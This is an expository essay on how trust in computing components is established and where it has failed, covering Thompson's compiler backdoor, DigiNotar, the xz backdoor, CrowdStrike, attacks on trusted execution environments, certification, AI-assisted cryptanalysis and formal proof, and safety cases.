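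They cautioned that the result concerned one application, with programs of between 327 and 1,004 lines. They concluded only that *N*-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it fails to work. A single version failed with an average probability of 0.0007, and a majority vote among three versions failed with a probability of 0.00004, roughly 17 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed with a probability of about 0.000001.

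Advocates of the method objected strongly, most prominently Algirdas Avižienis, who later helped define trust as accepted dependence. Knight and Leveson quote him and three of his former students in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics held that the experiment's student programmers had followed a "casual programming process" on a small problem with too little testing, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which programmers removed 82 faults from six versions before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical.

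Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because a voter compares outputs. In their own experiment, faults in apparently unrelated parts of two programs had often caused failures on the same input. They also noted that the Los Angeles specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the six teams little room to differ. They added that the published results included no test of independence.

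Knight and Leveson had better evidence than their critics on the narrow question of whether separately written programs fail independently. An experiment led by NASA produced 20 programs at four universities, using a method closely related to the critics' own. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, that experiment also found that the programs did not fail independently, and the group that analysed them included one of the critics, John Kelly. Voting helped there too, reducing the average failure rate from 0.006 for one version to 0.0002 for three. The critics may still have been right that a better process would produce fewer shared faults, but Knight and Leveson answered that nobody had yet run the controlled experiment that could show it.

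*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that at very high levels of reliability no experiment can justify the assumption of independence, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. The usual reading of the American rules allows critical systems in airliners at most one failure in a billion hours. At that rate, one copy of a program would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before failing.

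All these probabilities assume that inputs arrive by chance, but an adversary chooses them. Lampson observes that a system in ordinary use enters very few of its possible states, which is why software with thousands of bugs can have many happy users. Attackers try to push it into the other states. If the factory's inspectors both overlook one kind of crack, a supplier who knows this can send only parts with that crack, raising the miss rate from 5.3% to 100%. The supplier could also get bad parts past truly independent inspectors if he found out which faults make up the 1% that both miss.

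In the radar programs, a majority vote among three versions failed on average about once in 25,000 cases, but on the two cases where eight versions failed, a fifth of all possible teams of three would have failed. An enemy has some control over the radar reflections his missile produces and would look for cases like those two. A probability of failure is useful for planning against wear and honest mistakes, but against an attacker who can search for a weak spot and choose when to exploit it, it is more useful to know whether one exists and how hard it is to find.

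### A form for stating trust

Most organisations have no reliable failure rates for the things they trust, but they can write down what they rely on. A useful statement of trust has five parts: who relies on whom, for what, what breaks if the reliance is misplaced, what evidence supports it, and what the fallback is. Two statements for the school's server might look like this.

| | Operating system company | Administrator |
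|---|---|---|
| Who relies on whom | The school relies on the company | The school relies on its one administrator, a contractor |
| For what | To release only the updates it intends to release | To maintain the server without reading or copying the records |
| What breaks | A doctored update could send every record to a stranger | She could copy every record in an afternoon |
| Evidence | The server checks the company's digital signature on each update | References from two other schools |
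| Fallback | Disconnect the server and reinstall the previous version | None |

The second line matters because few people or companies deserve trust for everything. In Lampson's notation for authority in computer networks, one party likewise "speaks for" another only about a stated set of subjects. He also asks why anyone should believe the party that delegates the authority, and how they know the message came from it. The signature on an update helps only with the second question. It shows that someone with the company's key signed the update, but it can't show that the code is sound or that nobody has stolen the key.

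Comparing the third line with the fourth applies the principle of Ross and colleagues that a part should be as trustworthy as the worst consequence of its failure requires. Two references are weak evidence that someone who could copy every record is trustworthy. Reinstalling the old version after a bad update is also a weaker fallback than it looks, because it repairs the server but can't make a leaked record private again.

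The obvious place to start is the administrator, for whom the school has no fallback. The school could log who opens the records on a machine she can't alter, which might reveal a theft but wouldn't prevent it. Staff could also encrypt the records on their laptops before storing them, with keys that never reach the server. The administrator and the backup company could then no longer read the records, so neither would be on the list of trusted parts for this policy. The laptops were already on the list because staff read the records there. The drawbacks are that the server could no longer search the records and that losing a key could mean losing a record. If the laptops and the server get their updates from the same company, the school still trusts that company with everything.

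## Trusted components that failed

The school's search for trusted parts ended at the company that writes its operating system. If that company published its source code, the text its programmers write, the school could pay somebody to read it all and look for back doors. But the computer runs a binary, the machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from the source, so anyone who relies on reading the source still trusts the compiler.

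### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how he had tampered with a C compiler. He first added code that recognised the source of the Unix login program and mistranslated it, so that the finished program accepted either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would soon have noticed this code, so he added a second piece, which recognised the source of the compiler itself and put both additions back whenever someone compiled it. He compiled this version once, installed the binary as the official compiler, and deleted both additions from the source. From then on, the clean source produced a tampered compiler, which produced a tampered login program.

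The trick works because the C compiler is written in C, so each compiler binary is produced by an earlier one and can inherit behavior that is no longer in the source. Thompson gave a harmless example. To add support for `\v`, the symbol for a vertical tab, a programmer must first write its character code, 11, into the compiler's source. Once a binary contains that number, the programmer can define `\v` as `\v` in the source, and the 11 no longer appears there.

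The programmers who used Thompson's compiler could read the source code, which was the best evidence then available. The harm was slight. Wheeler reports in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson never released the compiler externally. A bug made it one byte longer each time it compiled itself. Its users noticed the growth and played with the compiler until they broke the part that reproduced the tampering. Thompson wasn't sure they ever realised what they had found.

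Thompson's moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", which rules out nearly all code. Wheeler replies that everyone has to trust other people, and that the real trouble was the lack of a practical way to check that a binary matches its source. He developed such a check from an idea of Henry Spencer's and called it diverse double-compiling. Write $C(b,s)$ for the binary that compiler $b$ produces from source $s$. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $s$ its published source, and $T$ a second compiler from somewhere else. The tester computes

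$$B_1 = C(T,s), \qquad B_2 = C(B_1,s),$$

and compares $B_2$ with $A$, bit by bit.

$B_1$ will normally differ from $A$, because $T$ and $A$ translate programs in different ways. But if $A$ is also a faithful compilation of $s$, the two should do the same job and so give identical results when each compiles $s$. In the simplest case, where $A$ was made by compiling $s$ with a copy of itself, that result is $A$. If $A$ contains Thompson's additions, $B_2$ will lack them and the comparison will fail, unless $T$ contains matching ones. The method also needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. Wheeler supplied a formal proof and tried the check on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that he had deliberately corrupted.

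$T$ is a trusted component of this test, and Wheeler advises the tester to choose a trustworthy one. It can be a poor compiler, or even contain malicious code, as long as nothing in it would affect this particular test. If $A$ passes, reading its source is a sound way to find out whether it is harmless, but the pass alone doesn't show that it is.

GNU Mes developers have used the method on their small compiler, which is meant as a clean starting point for building other software. They rebuilt it on three distributions (versions) of Linux, with three versions of GCC, and got identical binaries each time. Wheeler thinks this adds only limited confidence, because the three systems share so many parts. A flaw in a shared part could affect all three builds in the same way.

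A recent attack exploits that kind of sharing. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, tampered with `strip`, a utility that removes surplus information from finished programs, rather than with the compiler. They put one altered copy into the "seed", the set of ready-made programs from which the NixOS distribution builds everything else. When NixOS rebuilt `strip` from clean source, the altered copy processed the new one and infected it. Of the 3,791 programs in the graphical installer that they could start from a command line, all were infected except Firefox, whose build instructions skip `strip`. The installer still passed all of the distribution's functional tests for it.

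Diverse double-compiling would miss this because it varies the compiler but uses the same `strip` on both sides of the comparison. Reproducible builds, in which independent people rebuild a program and check that they get the same binary, would miss it too, because everyone who starts from the infected seed will reproduce the infection exactly. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) traces interest in this method back to Thompson's lecture. The better remedy is to reduce how much has to be trusted. Malka and colleagues point to GNU Guix, which has cut its seed to a few hundred bytes and builds the rest from source that people can inspect.

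### DigiNotar

When a browser connects to Google, it has to check that the other computer really is Google's. The site presents a certificate, a signed statement that links its name to a cryptographic key, and the browser accepts it if it was signed by a certificate authority on the browser's list. Any authority on the list can vouch for any site, so in 2011 a Gmail user in Iran depended on DigiNotar, a Dutch company on the list that she had probably never heard of.

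There was evidence that DigiNotar was trustworthy. In its *Independent Auditors' Report*, PricewaterhouseCoopers Advisory (2008) examined the company's service for "extended validation" certificates, which require stricter identity checks. The auditors tested controls and a selection of transactions, and found management's account of them fair except for one field missing from the certificates. They warned that fraud might escape detection and that later changes could invalidate their conclusions. Official supervision covered the certificates that stand in for handwritten signatures but not those that identify websites, according to the Dutch regulator ACM's decision, *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar*.

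The fullest account of what went wrong is Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), an investigation for the Dutch government. DigiNotar kept its certificate servers in a room protected by a hand scanner, a PIN and a pair of interlocking doors, but one or more intruders came in over the network. They broke into the public web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the protected part of the network on 1 July by tunnelling through other machines, and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. They eventually compromised all eight certificate servers. SC Media's *DigiNotar breach fallout widens as more details emerge* adds that some of DigiNotar's servers had no anti-virus software.

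On 19 July a routine test, which had not been working until that day, showed that some certificates had no matching record in DigiNotar's back office. The company revoked the rogue certificates it could find, and by the end of the month its staff believed they had contained the breach. But they had missed a certificate that covered Google's subdomains. In August somebody used it to impersonate Google on a large scale, probably after corrupting the directories that tell browsers where to find a site. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The count only roughly indicates how many people were affected, since several people can share one address and some old browsers did not appear in the data.

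Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates but could not say whether there were more. The servers kept their logs on their own disks, where the intruder had tampered with them, so the absence of a suspicious entry did not rule out further rogue certificates. DigiNotar also ran a service that browsers could query to check whether a certificate was still valid. Until 1 September, it returned "good" for any serial number it didn't recognise, which was the standard response at the time.

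The attack became public because Google's Chrome browser applied an extra check to Google's certificates, to guard against a bad certificate authority. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted the resulting warning on a support forum. On 3 September the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that still trusted DigiNotar did the same. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. The government took longer to stop depending on it. DigiNotar's certificates for government services stayed valid until 28 September, and the tax administration kept using some of the company's certificates even after a further round of revocations in November, after adding safeguards and accepting the remaining risk.

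The longer-term response was to make certificates public. *Certificate Transparency* (2011), a post on Adam Langley's blog ImperialViolet, outlined his and Ben Laurie's plan to put the certificates that authorities issued in a public log. A website would present proof that its certificate was in the log, the browser would check the proof, and website owners would watch for certificates they had never requested. Nobody can quietly remove an entry, because the logs only allow additions and anyone can verify them. Laurie's later draft standard therefore calls the logs "untrusted", in the engineer's sense that security should not depend on their operators' honesty.

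The logs give the victim a chance to notice a rogue certificate if somebody is watching, but they don't stop an authority from issuing one. DigiNotar, as Laurie points out in *Certificate Transparency*, had known of its breach for more than a month before the public did. With a log, Google could have found out without waiting for DigiNotar to disclose it. Chrome and Safari now help enforce the system, according to the Certificate Transparency project's website, and site owners can subscribe to a service that alerts them to new certificates in their name.

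### The xz backdoor

The school's staff log in to their server with SSH, so SSH was on the list of trusted parts. The list did not include xz, a free data compression program. SSH doesn't use xz directly, but Debian and several other Linux distributions modify SSH so that it can report its status to another part of the system. That part loads liblzma, the xz project's library. An administrator could read all of SSH's own source without learning that xz was connected to it.

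Someone put a backdoor into two releases of xz, which Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates to late February and 9 March 2024. Most of the malicious code was in the project's public repository, disguised as two compressed test files. Another part was only in the release packages that distributions download, so a volunteer who inspected the repository would have seen nothing wrong. The attacker could make the code people ran differ from the code they read just by publishing packages that differed slightly from the repository, without the self-reproducing compiler that Thompson needed.

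The distributions relied on the standing of the person who made the releases, a volunteer known as Jia Tan, who had contributed to xz for about two years. Freund (2024) was the first to report the backdoor, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. He considered whether an outsider might have taken over the volunteer's computer, but thought direct involvement more likely because the same person had been discussing "fixes" on several mailing lists (quoted in Delalande 2024). Liguori (2024) replied that the culprit clearly had the key for signing releases, so a valid signature did not show that a release was safe. He advised against trusting even the older packages on the project's site, which the same person could easily have altered.

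Andres Freund found the backdoor by accident, after noticing that SSH logins were using too much processing power on Debian's development version and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems. He announced the cause on 29 March, and the distributions issued updates. Linux Compatible notes that most of the affected distributions were very new or continuously took in new software. Slower distributions had not yet adopted the bad releases, so their caution about new versions also protected them, although it would only have delayed their exposure if Freund had not been curious.

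Trusting a person also means trusting everything else that person can change. The same contributor had been involved in a recent set of proposed changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, so Delalande hoped those changes would get extra scrutiny.

### The CrowdStrike update

The failure that hit CrowdStrike's customers on 19 July 2024 was not caused by an attack. CrowdStrike's Falcon product monitors computers for signs of intrusion. Part of it runs inside the Windows kernel, where a mistake can crash the whole machine. Customers accepted this risk because a program with fewer privileges could detect less of what an intruder does.

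On that day, CrowdStrike sent out a small configuration file. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the program that validated the file checked it as if Falcon would supply 21 values, but Falcon supplied only 20. The new file required Falcon to examine the twenty-first, so Falcon read past the end of the list and Windows crashed.

Before the failure, the file had passed validation, and earlier files of the same type had worked on customers' machines. Those earlier files allowed any value in the twenty-first position, so Falcon never had to read that position, and their success showed only that the product worked when the faulty part wasn't used.

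Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines. By 29 July about 99% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online, which is close to normal because the number online varies by around 1% from week to week. Having a spare server was of little use to customers who ran Falcon on both the spare and the main server.

A crash like this would have kept the school's staff from reaching the records, as a power cut would, but it would not have let a stranger read them. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* argues that an attacker could not have used the faulty read to gain privileges or run code.

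CrowdStrike later promised to release such files in stages, so that a bad one would reach fewer machines before someone noticed. According to SecurityWeek, the company also promised to work with Microsoft on safer access to the kernel. Staged releases make customers less dependent on any one file being correct, but the product keeps the same privileges.

### Attacks on trusted execution environments

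Someone who rents a computer in the cloud normally has to trust the company that owns it. A trusted execution environment is a set of protections in the processor that encrypt a program's memory and are meant to isolate it from the rest of the machine. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes the aim as reducing the trust that users must place in remote servers. Intel and AMD build such protections into their server processors, and Nvidia offers a version for the graphics chips that run AI models. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) lists cloud services, finance, defence contractors and AI among the users.

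The customer's evidence is attestation, the signed report on what a machine is running. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed how to forge it. They placed a device between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The encryption was deterministic, so the same data stored at the same place always looked the same when encrypted. The researchers could therefore see when a value repeated, and they used such patterns to work out secret keys. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with earlier estimates of around $170,000.

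In the TEE.fail attack, researchers stole keys, including some that sign attestation reports. They said on their website that they had taken these from "fully updated machines in trusted status" (The Hacker News, 2025). An attacker with such a key can run a customer's AI workload on an unprotected machine and still send back a report that passes the check. Two other attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier.

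Intel and AMD do not plan to issue a fix, according to SC Media. They say physical attacks fall outside the threat model, the set of attacks a product is designed to resist. SecurityWeek confirms that TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine. The companies' reply is fair as an account of what they undertook to prevent. A remote attacker who takes over the server's operating system still can't attach a device to its memory.

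For many customers, though, accepting this reply means losing the main benefit. They hoped not to have to trust the cloud company's own staff, who can most easily open its servers. Under the makers' threat model, a customer relies on the chip to keep out software attacks and on the cloud company to control who touches the chip. That may be sensible, but the company is still a trusted party for the secrecy of the data.

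Customers also had earlier warnings. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 attack that defeated part of AMD's protection using software alone, and a weakness that Google found in February 2025 in how AMD's chips checked updates to their internal code. Between those two events, the three largest cloud companies began to promote this kind of hardware for AI.

### What people knew beforehand

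In most of these cases, somebody knew about the dependence before the failure.

| Component | What was known beforehand |
|---|---|
| Thompson's compiler | An Air Force review of an earlier system, Multics, had described the danger, and Thompson credited it |
| DigiNotar | Browser makers kept the list of authorities, and an intruder had breached another authority, Comodo, in March 2011 |
| xz | Distributions' own package records contained the link to SSH, but few people had reason to follow it |
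| CrowdStrike's Falcon | Customers had installed a product that ran in the Windows kernel |
| Trusted execution environments | The makers had excluded physical attacks from the threat model |

Only xz comes close to the hidden dependence Lamport described, on components one may not know exist. In the other cases, the people who knew about the dependence usually were not the ones a failure would harm, or they knew and had no fallback. Google was the exception, because it had built a second check for its own sites. By the measure of Avižienis and colleagues, it therefore trusted DigiNotar less than other website owners did.

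The word "trusted" is harder to blame. Nothing suggests that it influenced anyone's decision to use xz or Falcon. DigiNotar called itself a "Trusted Third Party", but this was the industry's usual term for such companies, and Fox-IT does not suggest that it made anyone less careful. Browsers accepted the rogue certificates because DigiNotar was on their "trust lists", and would have done so whatever the lists were called.

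Trusted execution environments offer the best case against the word "trusted", since it is in the product's name and the forged reports exploited a status called "trusted". Wombatech blames "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" among the companies that use the hardware. But a specific promise, such as that nobody at the cloud company can see the data, could have misled a customer whatever the product was called. To show that the label itself did harm, a critic would need to find a customer who read "trusted", took it to cover physical attacks and skipped a precaution as a result. Such customers may well exist, but the case against the label is so far an inference made after the attacks.

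## How a component is shown to be trustworthy

Most of the components in those failures came with evidence that they were sound. DigiNotar had an auditors' report, CrowdStrike's file had passed validation, and the forged attestation reports had valid signatures. In each case the evidence covered less than the people relying on it needed. Engineers call such evidence, and the argument built on it, "assurance". Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020) defines it as an estimate of the likelihood that a system will not fail "in a particular way". The qualification matters because each kind of evidence covers some ways of failing and misses others.

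### Testing

The simplest evidence is a run of tests without a failure. Suppose a component fails on each trial with probability $p$, and the trials are independent. It then passes all $n$ trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. To turn a clean record into a bound on $p$, a tester can find the failure rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

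$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a component passes $n$ trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about $3/n$. A bound of one in a million therefore takes about three million trials. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than one in twenty runs of $n$ trials would finish without a failure. It is not the probability that this component's failure rate is below the bound, which also depends on how good such components usually are.

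Each of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs had to pass 200 tests, which gives a bound of 1.5% on its failure rate. The worst program later failed on just under 1% of a million cases, so the bound held. But a program that fails 1% of the time has about a 13% chance of passing 200 tests, so the tests could not reliably distinguish it from the six programs that never failed. To show that a program meets the airliner standard of one failure in a billion hours, the rule requires three billion hours without a failure, which would take a single copy about 342,000 years.

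One failure during the run raises the bound to about $4.7/n$. If the developers then fix the fault, they have a new component, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the inputs the component will receive in use. CrowdStrike's earlier files had not made Falcon read the twenty-first value, so no number of successes with them could have bounded the chance of a crash on a file that did.

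Random testing is much less reliable when an attacker may have planted the flaw. Irvine, in *Security*, imagines a login program with a hidden function that gives full control of the system to anyone who enters a particular eight-character name and eight-character password. There are about $10^{38}$ combinations, and she estimates that a billion fast machines would need $10^{14}$ years to try them all, some 10,000 times the age of the universe. Three million random logins would almost certainly turn up nothing. The tester would be correct to put the failure rate on random inputs below one in a million, and the true rate is far lower. But the person who planted the function knows what to type and can trigger it every time.

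Reading the code may not help either. In Irvine's example the secret is disguised, and the code that looks for it is in the sound card's driver. She also describes a team in the 1960s that planted something in an operating system's code and told the developers, who still couldn't find it. Irvine adapts the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark about bugs to say that testing can show the presence of malicious additions but never their absence. Developers of AI models face the same problem with a far larger range of possible inputs.

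Tests still catch obvious flaws, and hired penetration testers catch some that are less obvious. Irvine describes a method in which a team lists the flaws a system might have, ranks them, tries to confirm them, and checks whether each confirmed flaw belongs to a family of similar ones. She considers the resulting assurance directly proportional to the team's expertise, so a clean report from a weak team is little evidence that the system is secure.

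### Evaluation and certification

Most buyers can't assemble a team competent to examine a security product. Anderson compares the market for these products to the used-car market, where bad products drive out good ones because customers can't tell them apart. Evaluation schemes try to solve this by having one competent body examine a product on behalf of all its buyers.

The Orange Book sorted computer systems into seven classes, and each class from C1 upwards added to the requirements of the one before.

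| Class | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| D | None; this class was for systems that failed to qualify for a higher one |
| C1 | Some system of access control |
| C2 | Controls like those of a carefully configured commercial system |
| B1 | Mandatory access control, with rules that users cannot waive |
| B2 | A search for hidden channels that leak data, a protected path from the user to the trusted computing base, and severe penetration testing |
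| B3 | A minimal, tamper-resistant trusted computing base, with formal analysis and testing |
| A1 | Formal verification |

A system's class determined how wide a range of classification levels it could handle at once. A B3 system could handle Unclassified, Confidential and Secret files together, or Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, but not all four levels. A system thus had to show more trustworthiness before anyone depended on it for more, a rule that Benzel and colleagues later wrote as an inequality.

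In the mid-1990s the United States and its allies agreed to replace their national schemes with the Common Criteria, which allow for many security policies. A protection profile sets out the requirements for a class of product, such as smartcards or firewalls. A laboratory examines a product at one of seven assurance levels, from EAL1, which requires only functional testing, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. In 2020, 85 of the 1,472 certified products were at EAL6 or above.

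The level measures how rigorously the laboratory checked the claims, and a buyer has to read the profile to find out what the claims were. Anderson gives the example of smartcards that make legally binding signatures. A card may meet its profile perfectly and still sign whatever the computer sends it, including a document that a virus has substituted. The owner needs a way to see what the card is signing, but the profiles left this problem out because it was too hard.

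Security chips hold the secret keys in bank cards and passports. Their makers submit them to the strictest of these evaluations, but researchers have found serious flaws in them. The ROCA attack of 2017 exploited a flaw in chips from the German company Infineon. The chips chose the prime numbers for RSA, a common encryption and signature method, from too narrow a family, so an attacker could work out some private keys from the public ones. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) ranks ROCA among the most important flaws that independent researchers have found in such chips.

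Roche's own discovery also concerned Infineon. It affected the YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to prove their identity when they log in. To sign a message, the chip picks a fresh secret number $k$ and publishes a signature made of two numbers, $r$ and $s$. If $h$ is the digest of the message and $N$ a public constant, anyone who learns $k$ can compute the private key:

$$d = r^{-1}(ks - h) \bmod N.$$

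The time the chip took for one step of its calculation with $k$ depended on secret values. Roche opened a device, held a probe over the chip for a few minutes, and recovered the key from the chip's electromagnetic signals. A thief who did this could return the device and keep a working clone. Roche still advises people to use an affected YubiKey rather than none, because its main purpose is to stop fake websites from stealing logins, and the attack requires physical access.

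Roche estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years, during which the chips and their software went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, all at the top two levels of vulnerability analysis. Infineon wrote a patch, and heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by Germany's information security office needed new certificates, because they met the criteria only with updated software.

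The 80 evaluations probably all missed the flaw because the evaluators shared a blind spot. If each had independently had even a 10% chance of finding it, all 80 would have missed it only about once in 4,600 times. Roche believes that nobody had previously demonstrated an attack of this type on the standard form of the algorithm involved, so a laboratory checking for known attacks would have had no reason to try it.

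### Who pays the evaluator

Anderson tends to focus more on who pays for the evaluation. Under the Orange Book, a government agency evaluated the products that government departments relied on, and the taxpayer paid. The evaluators had little reason to be lenient or to hurry. An evaluation could take two or three years, and the approved products were always obsolete.

A European scheme then let vendors arrange their own evaluations, and the Common Criteria kept this arrangement for all but the highest evaluation levels. Vendors began to look for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions or charged the least. Anderson writes that no laboratory ever lost its licence for cutting corners under the European scheme, though in theory one could. He describes German evaluations as almost impossibly difficult and says they cost about three times as much as Hungarian ones. He also says that laboratories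 in Spain and Hungary are lenient with their customers.

The incentive is real, but it does not explain EUCLEAK very well, since Germany had certified affected chips. Public evaluators are not always independent either. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's engineers do much of the safety certification it had once done itself. On the 737 Max, Boeing made a flight control program depend on a single sensor of a kind that birds and ground staff often damage. Two crashes killed 346 people. According to Anderson, the agency had come to see its role as supporting the company.

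### Expert review

Instead of paying a laboratory to test a design, cryptographers can publish it and invite everybody to break it. In 2022 NIST called for new digital signature schemes that would withstand attacks by quantum computers. One candidate, HAWK, came from an international team that included researchers from Leiden University and the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK passed two rounds of expert review over two years and reached the third.

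In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a serious attack on HAWK in about 60 hours. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the cost at roughly $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points on which HAWK is based. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would permit an attack if someone could find it efficiently. Two copies of the model worked on this idea, and one rejected it as infeasible while the other found a way to make it work.

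For HAWK-256, a small version the designers had offered as a challenge, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended, which would reduce the efficiency that had been HAWK's main attraction. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, a day after Anthropic announced the attack.

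The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), notes that the attack required no fundamentally new mathematics and extended tools that specialists already knew. The reviewers therefore had the means to find it, but missed it in two years of review. Green thinks there have never been enough people working on such problems, even the older ones.

Anthropic presents the episode as the review process working as it should, since the flaw was found before anyone deployed HAWK. That is fair, given that SIKE, an earlier candidate in a NIST competition, was broken in an hour on a laptop. But the attack also makes other designs' older clean records weaker evidence of security. Those records show only that reviewers found nothing with the methods and time they had, and a non-specialist with an AI model can now make a serious search for $100,000.

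AI also produces claims faster than people can check them. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running it against the small version. The same model found an attack on a shortened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, that is faster than earlier attacks but still far too slow to run. Finding it took the model a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right.

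### Formal proof

When a result can't be checked by running it, a computer may be able to check a proof of it instead. A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a program called a proof checker can process. Proofs about software can cover every input of a given kind, including those an attacker would pick, so they are the natural way to handle Irvine's $10^{38}$ passwords.

Formal proofs of software used to take a great deal of work. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, the small core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4's 8,700 lines of C required 200,000 lines of proof, which took 20 person-years. The original proof, from 2009, showed that the C code met its specification, assuming that the compiler, the hand-written machine-level code and the hardware were all correct. *Provably Trustworthy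 Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) describes how the seL4 team later extended the work to the binary that the processor runs. A proof about the binary doesn't depend on the compiler, so Thompson's trick would not get past it.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem showed how much AI had reduced the work of formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many odd inputs to see whether it crashes, and proved that no input under 64 megabytes could make the tested programs crash. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian site OpenNET, reports that the proofs ran to about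 180 million lines and that the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

The checker rejects any wrong step, so nobody has to read 180 million lines or believe that Claude reasons well. Claude could therefore write the proofs without becoming a trusted component, in the engineer's sense, of the argument that they are valid.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 particular entry points into the libraries, on a modelled computer with a RISC-V processor running Linux, and rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. This falls short of proving the libraries secure, because a library could meet all these conditions and still return wrong answers or contain a well-made back door that causes no crashes.

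A proof also relies on trusted components. For one project that uses the proof checker Lean, the Ethereum Foundation lists as trusted the checker and its logic, the specifications, and the tools that translate the real system into Lean's language. It leaves out Lean's elaborator, which turns what a person writes into the form the checker reads, because a bug there could not make the checker accept a contradiction. But the foundation acknowledges that such a bug could lead the checker to approve a valid proof of the wrong statement. Anyone who relies on the proof to show that the *intended* statement is true therefore also trusts the elaborator.

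The specification is the easiest of these to get wrong. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the verification company Cryspen, found an error in Cryspen's formal specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys. The error had been there since the first version, in August 2024. Comparing the program with the specification might have exposed it, but the developers had set the checker to accept that part without proof, while the project's status page listed that part as verified. Writing for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) says that one must be precise about what a proof guarantees and that the company has begun to revise its documentation.

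Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, expect more trouble of this kind as AI makes proofs easy to produce, because the hard part is now deciding what to prove and how to model the system. Better models help. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify a small operating system kernel against a model of the processor that includes interrupts and power failures. But every model omits something. If a model assumes that work the processor has undone leaves no trace, someone could prove that a program keeps a secret even though a Spectre attack would reveal it.

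Moving trust this way is still usually an improvement. A proof checker can be small, and thousands of projects can share one, so experts have good reason to examine it closely. But a flaw in it would undermine all those projects, and an AI model searching for any proof the checker will accept might be the first to find the flaw.

### Safety cases

A real system needs several kinds of evidence, and somebody has to show how they fit together. A safety case does this with a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long used safety cases, and OpenAI has recently adopted the method. The writer starts with one broad claim, divides it into narrower claims that should together imply it, and keeps dividing until each claim rests on evidence or a stated assumption.

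For the school's server, the broad claim might be that only staff can read the pupils' records. A first attempt could divide it as follows.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SSH admits only staff | Tests, and public review of its source code | A hidden function in a library that SSH loads |
| Every update comes from the operating system company | A signature check | Somebody has stolen the signing key |
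| The administrator does not copy the records | Two references | Nearly everything |

Setting the argument out this way lets a critic dispute one step at a time. The third claim is the weakest. The division also omits the company that stores the weekly backup, so all three claims could be true while a stranger at that company reads the records.

The writer of a safety case may be the least likely person to notice such a gap. Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment with 27 programs, has objected that the method invites confirmation bias, because people asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to discount the rest. She thinks they should try to show that it is unsafe.

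The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had widely assumed it was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. Their work became a paperwork exercise, and they missed the danger.

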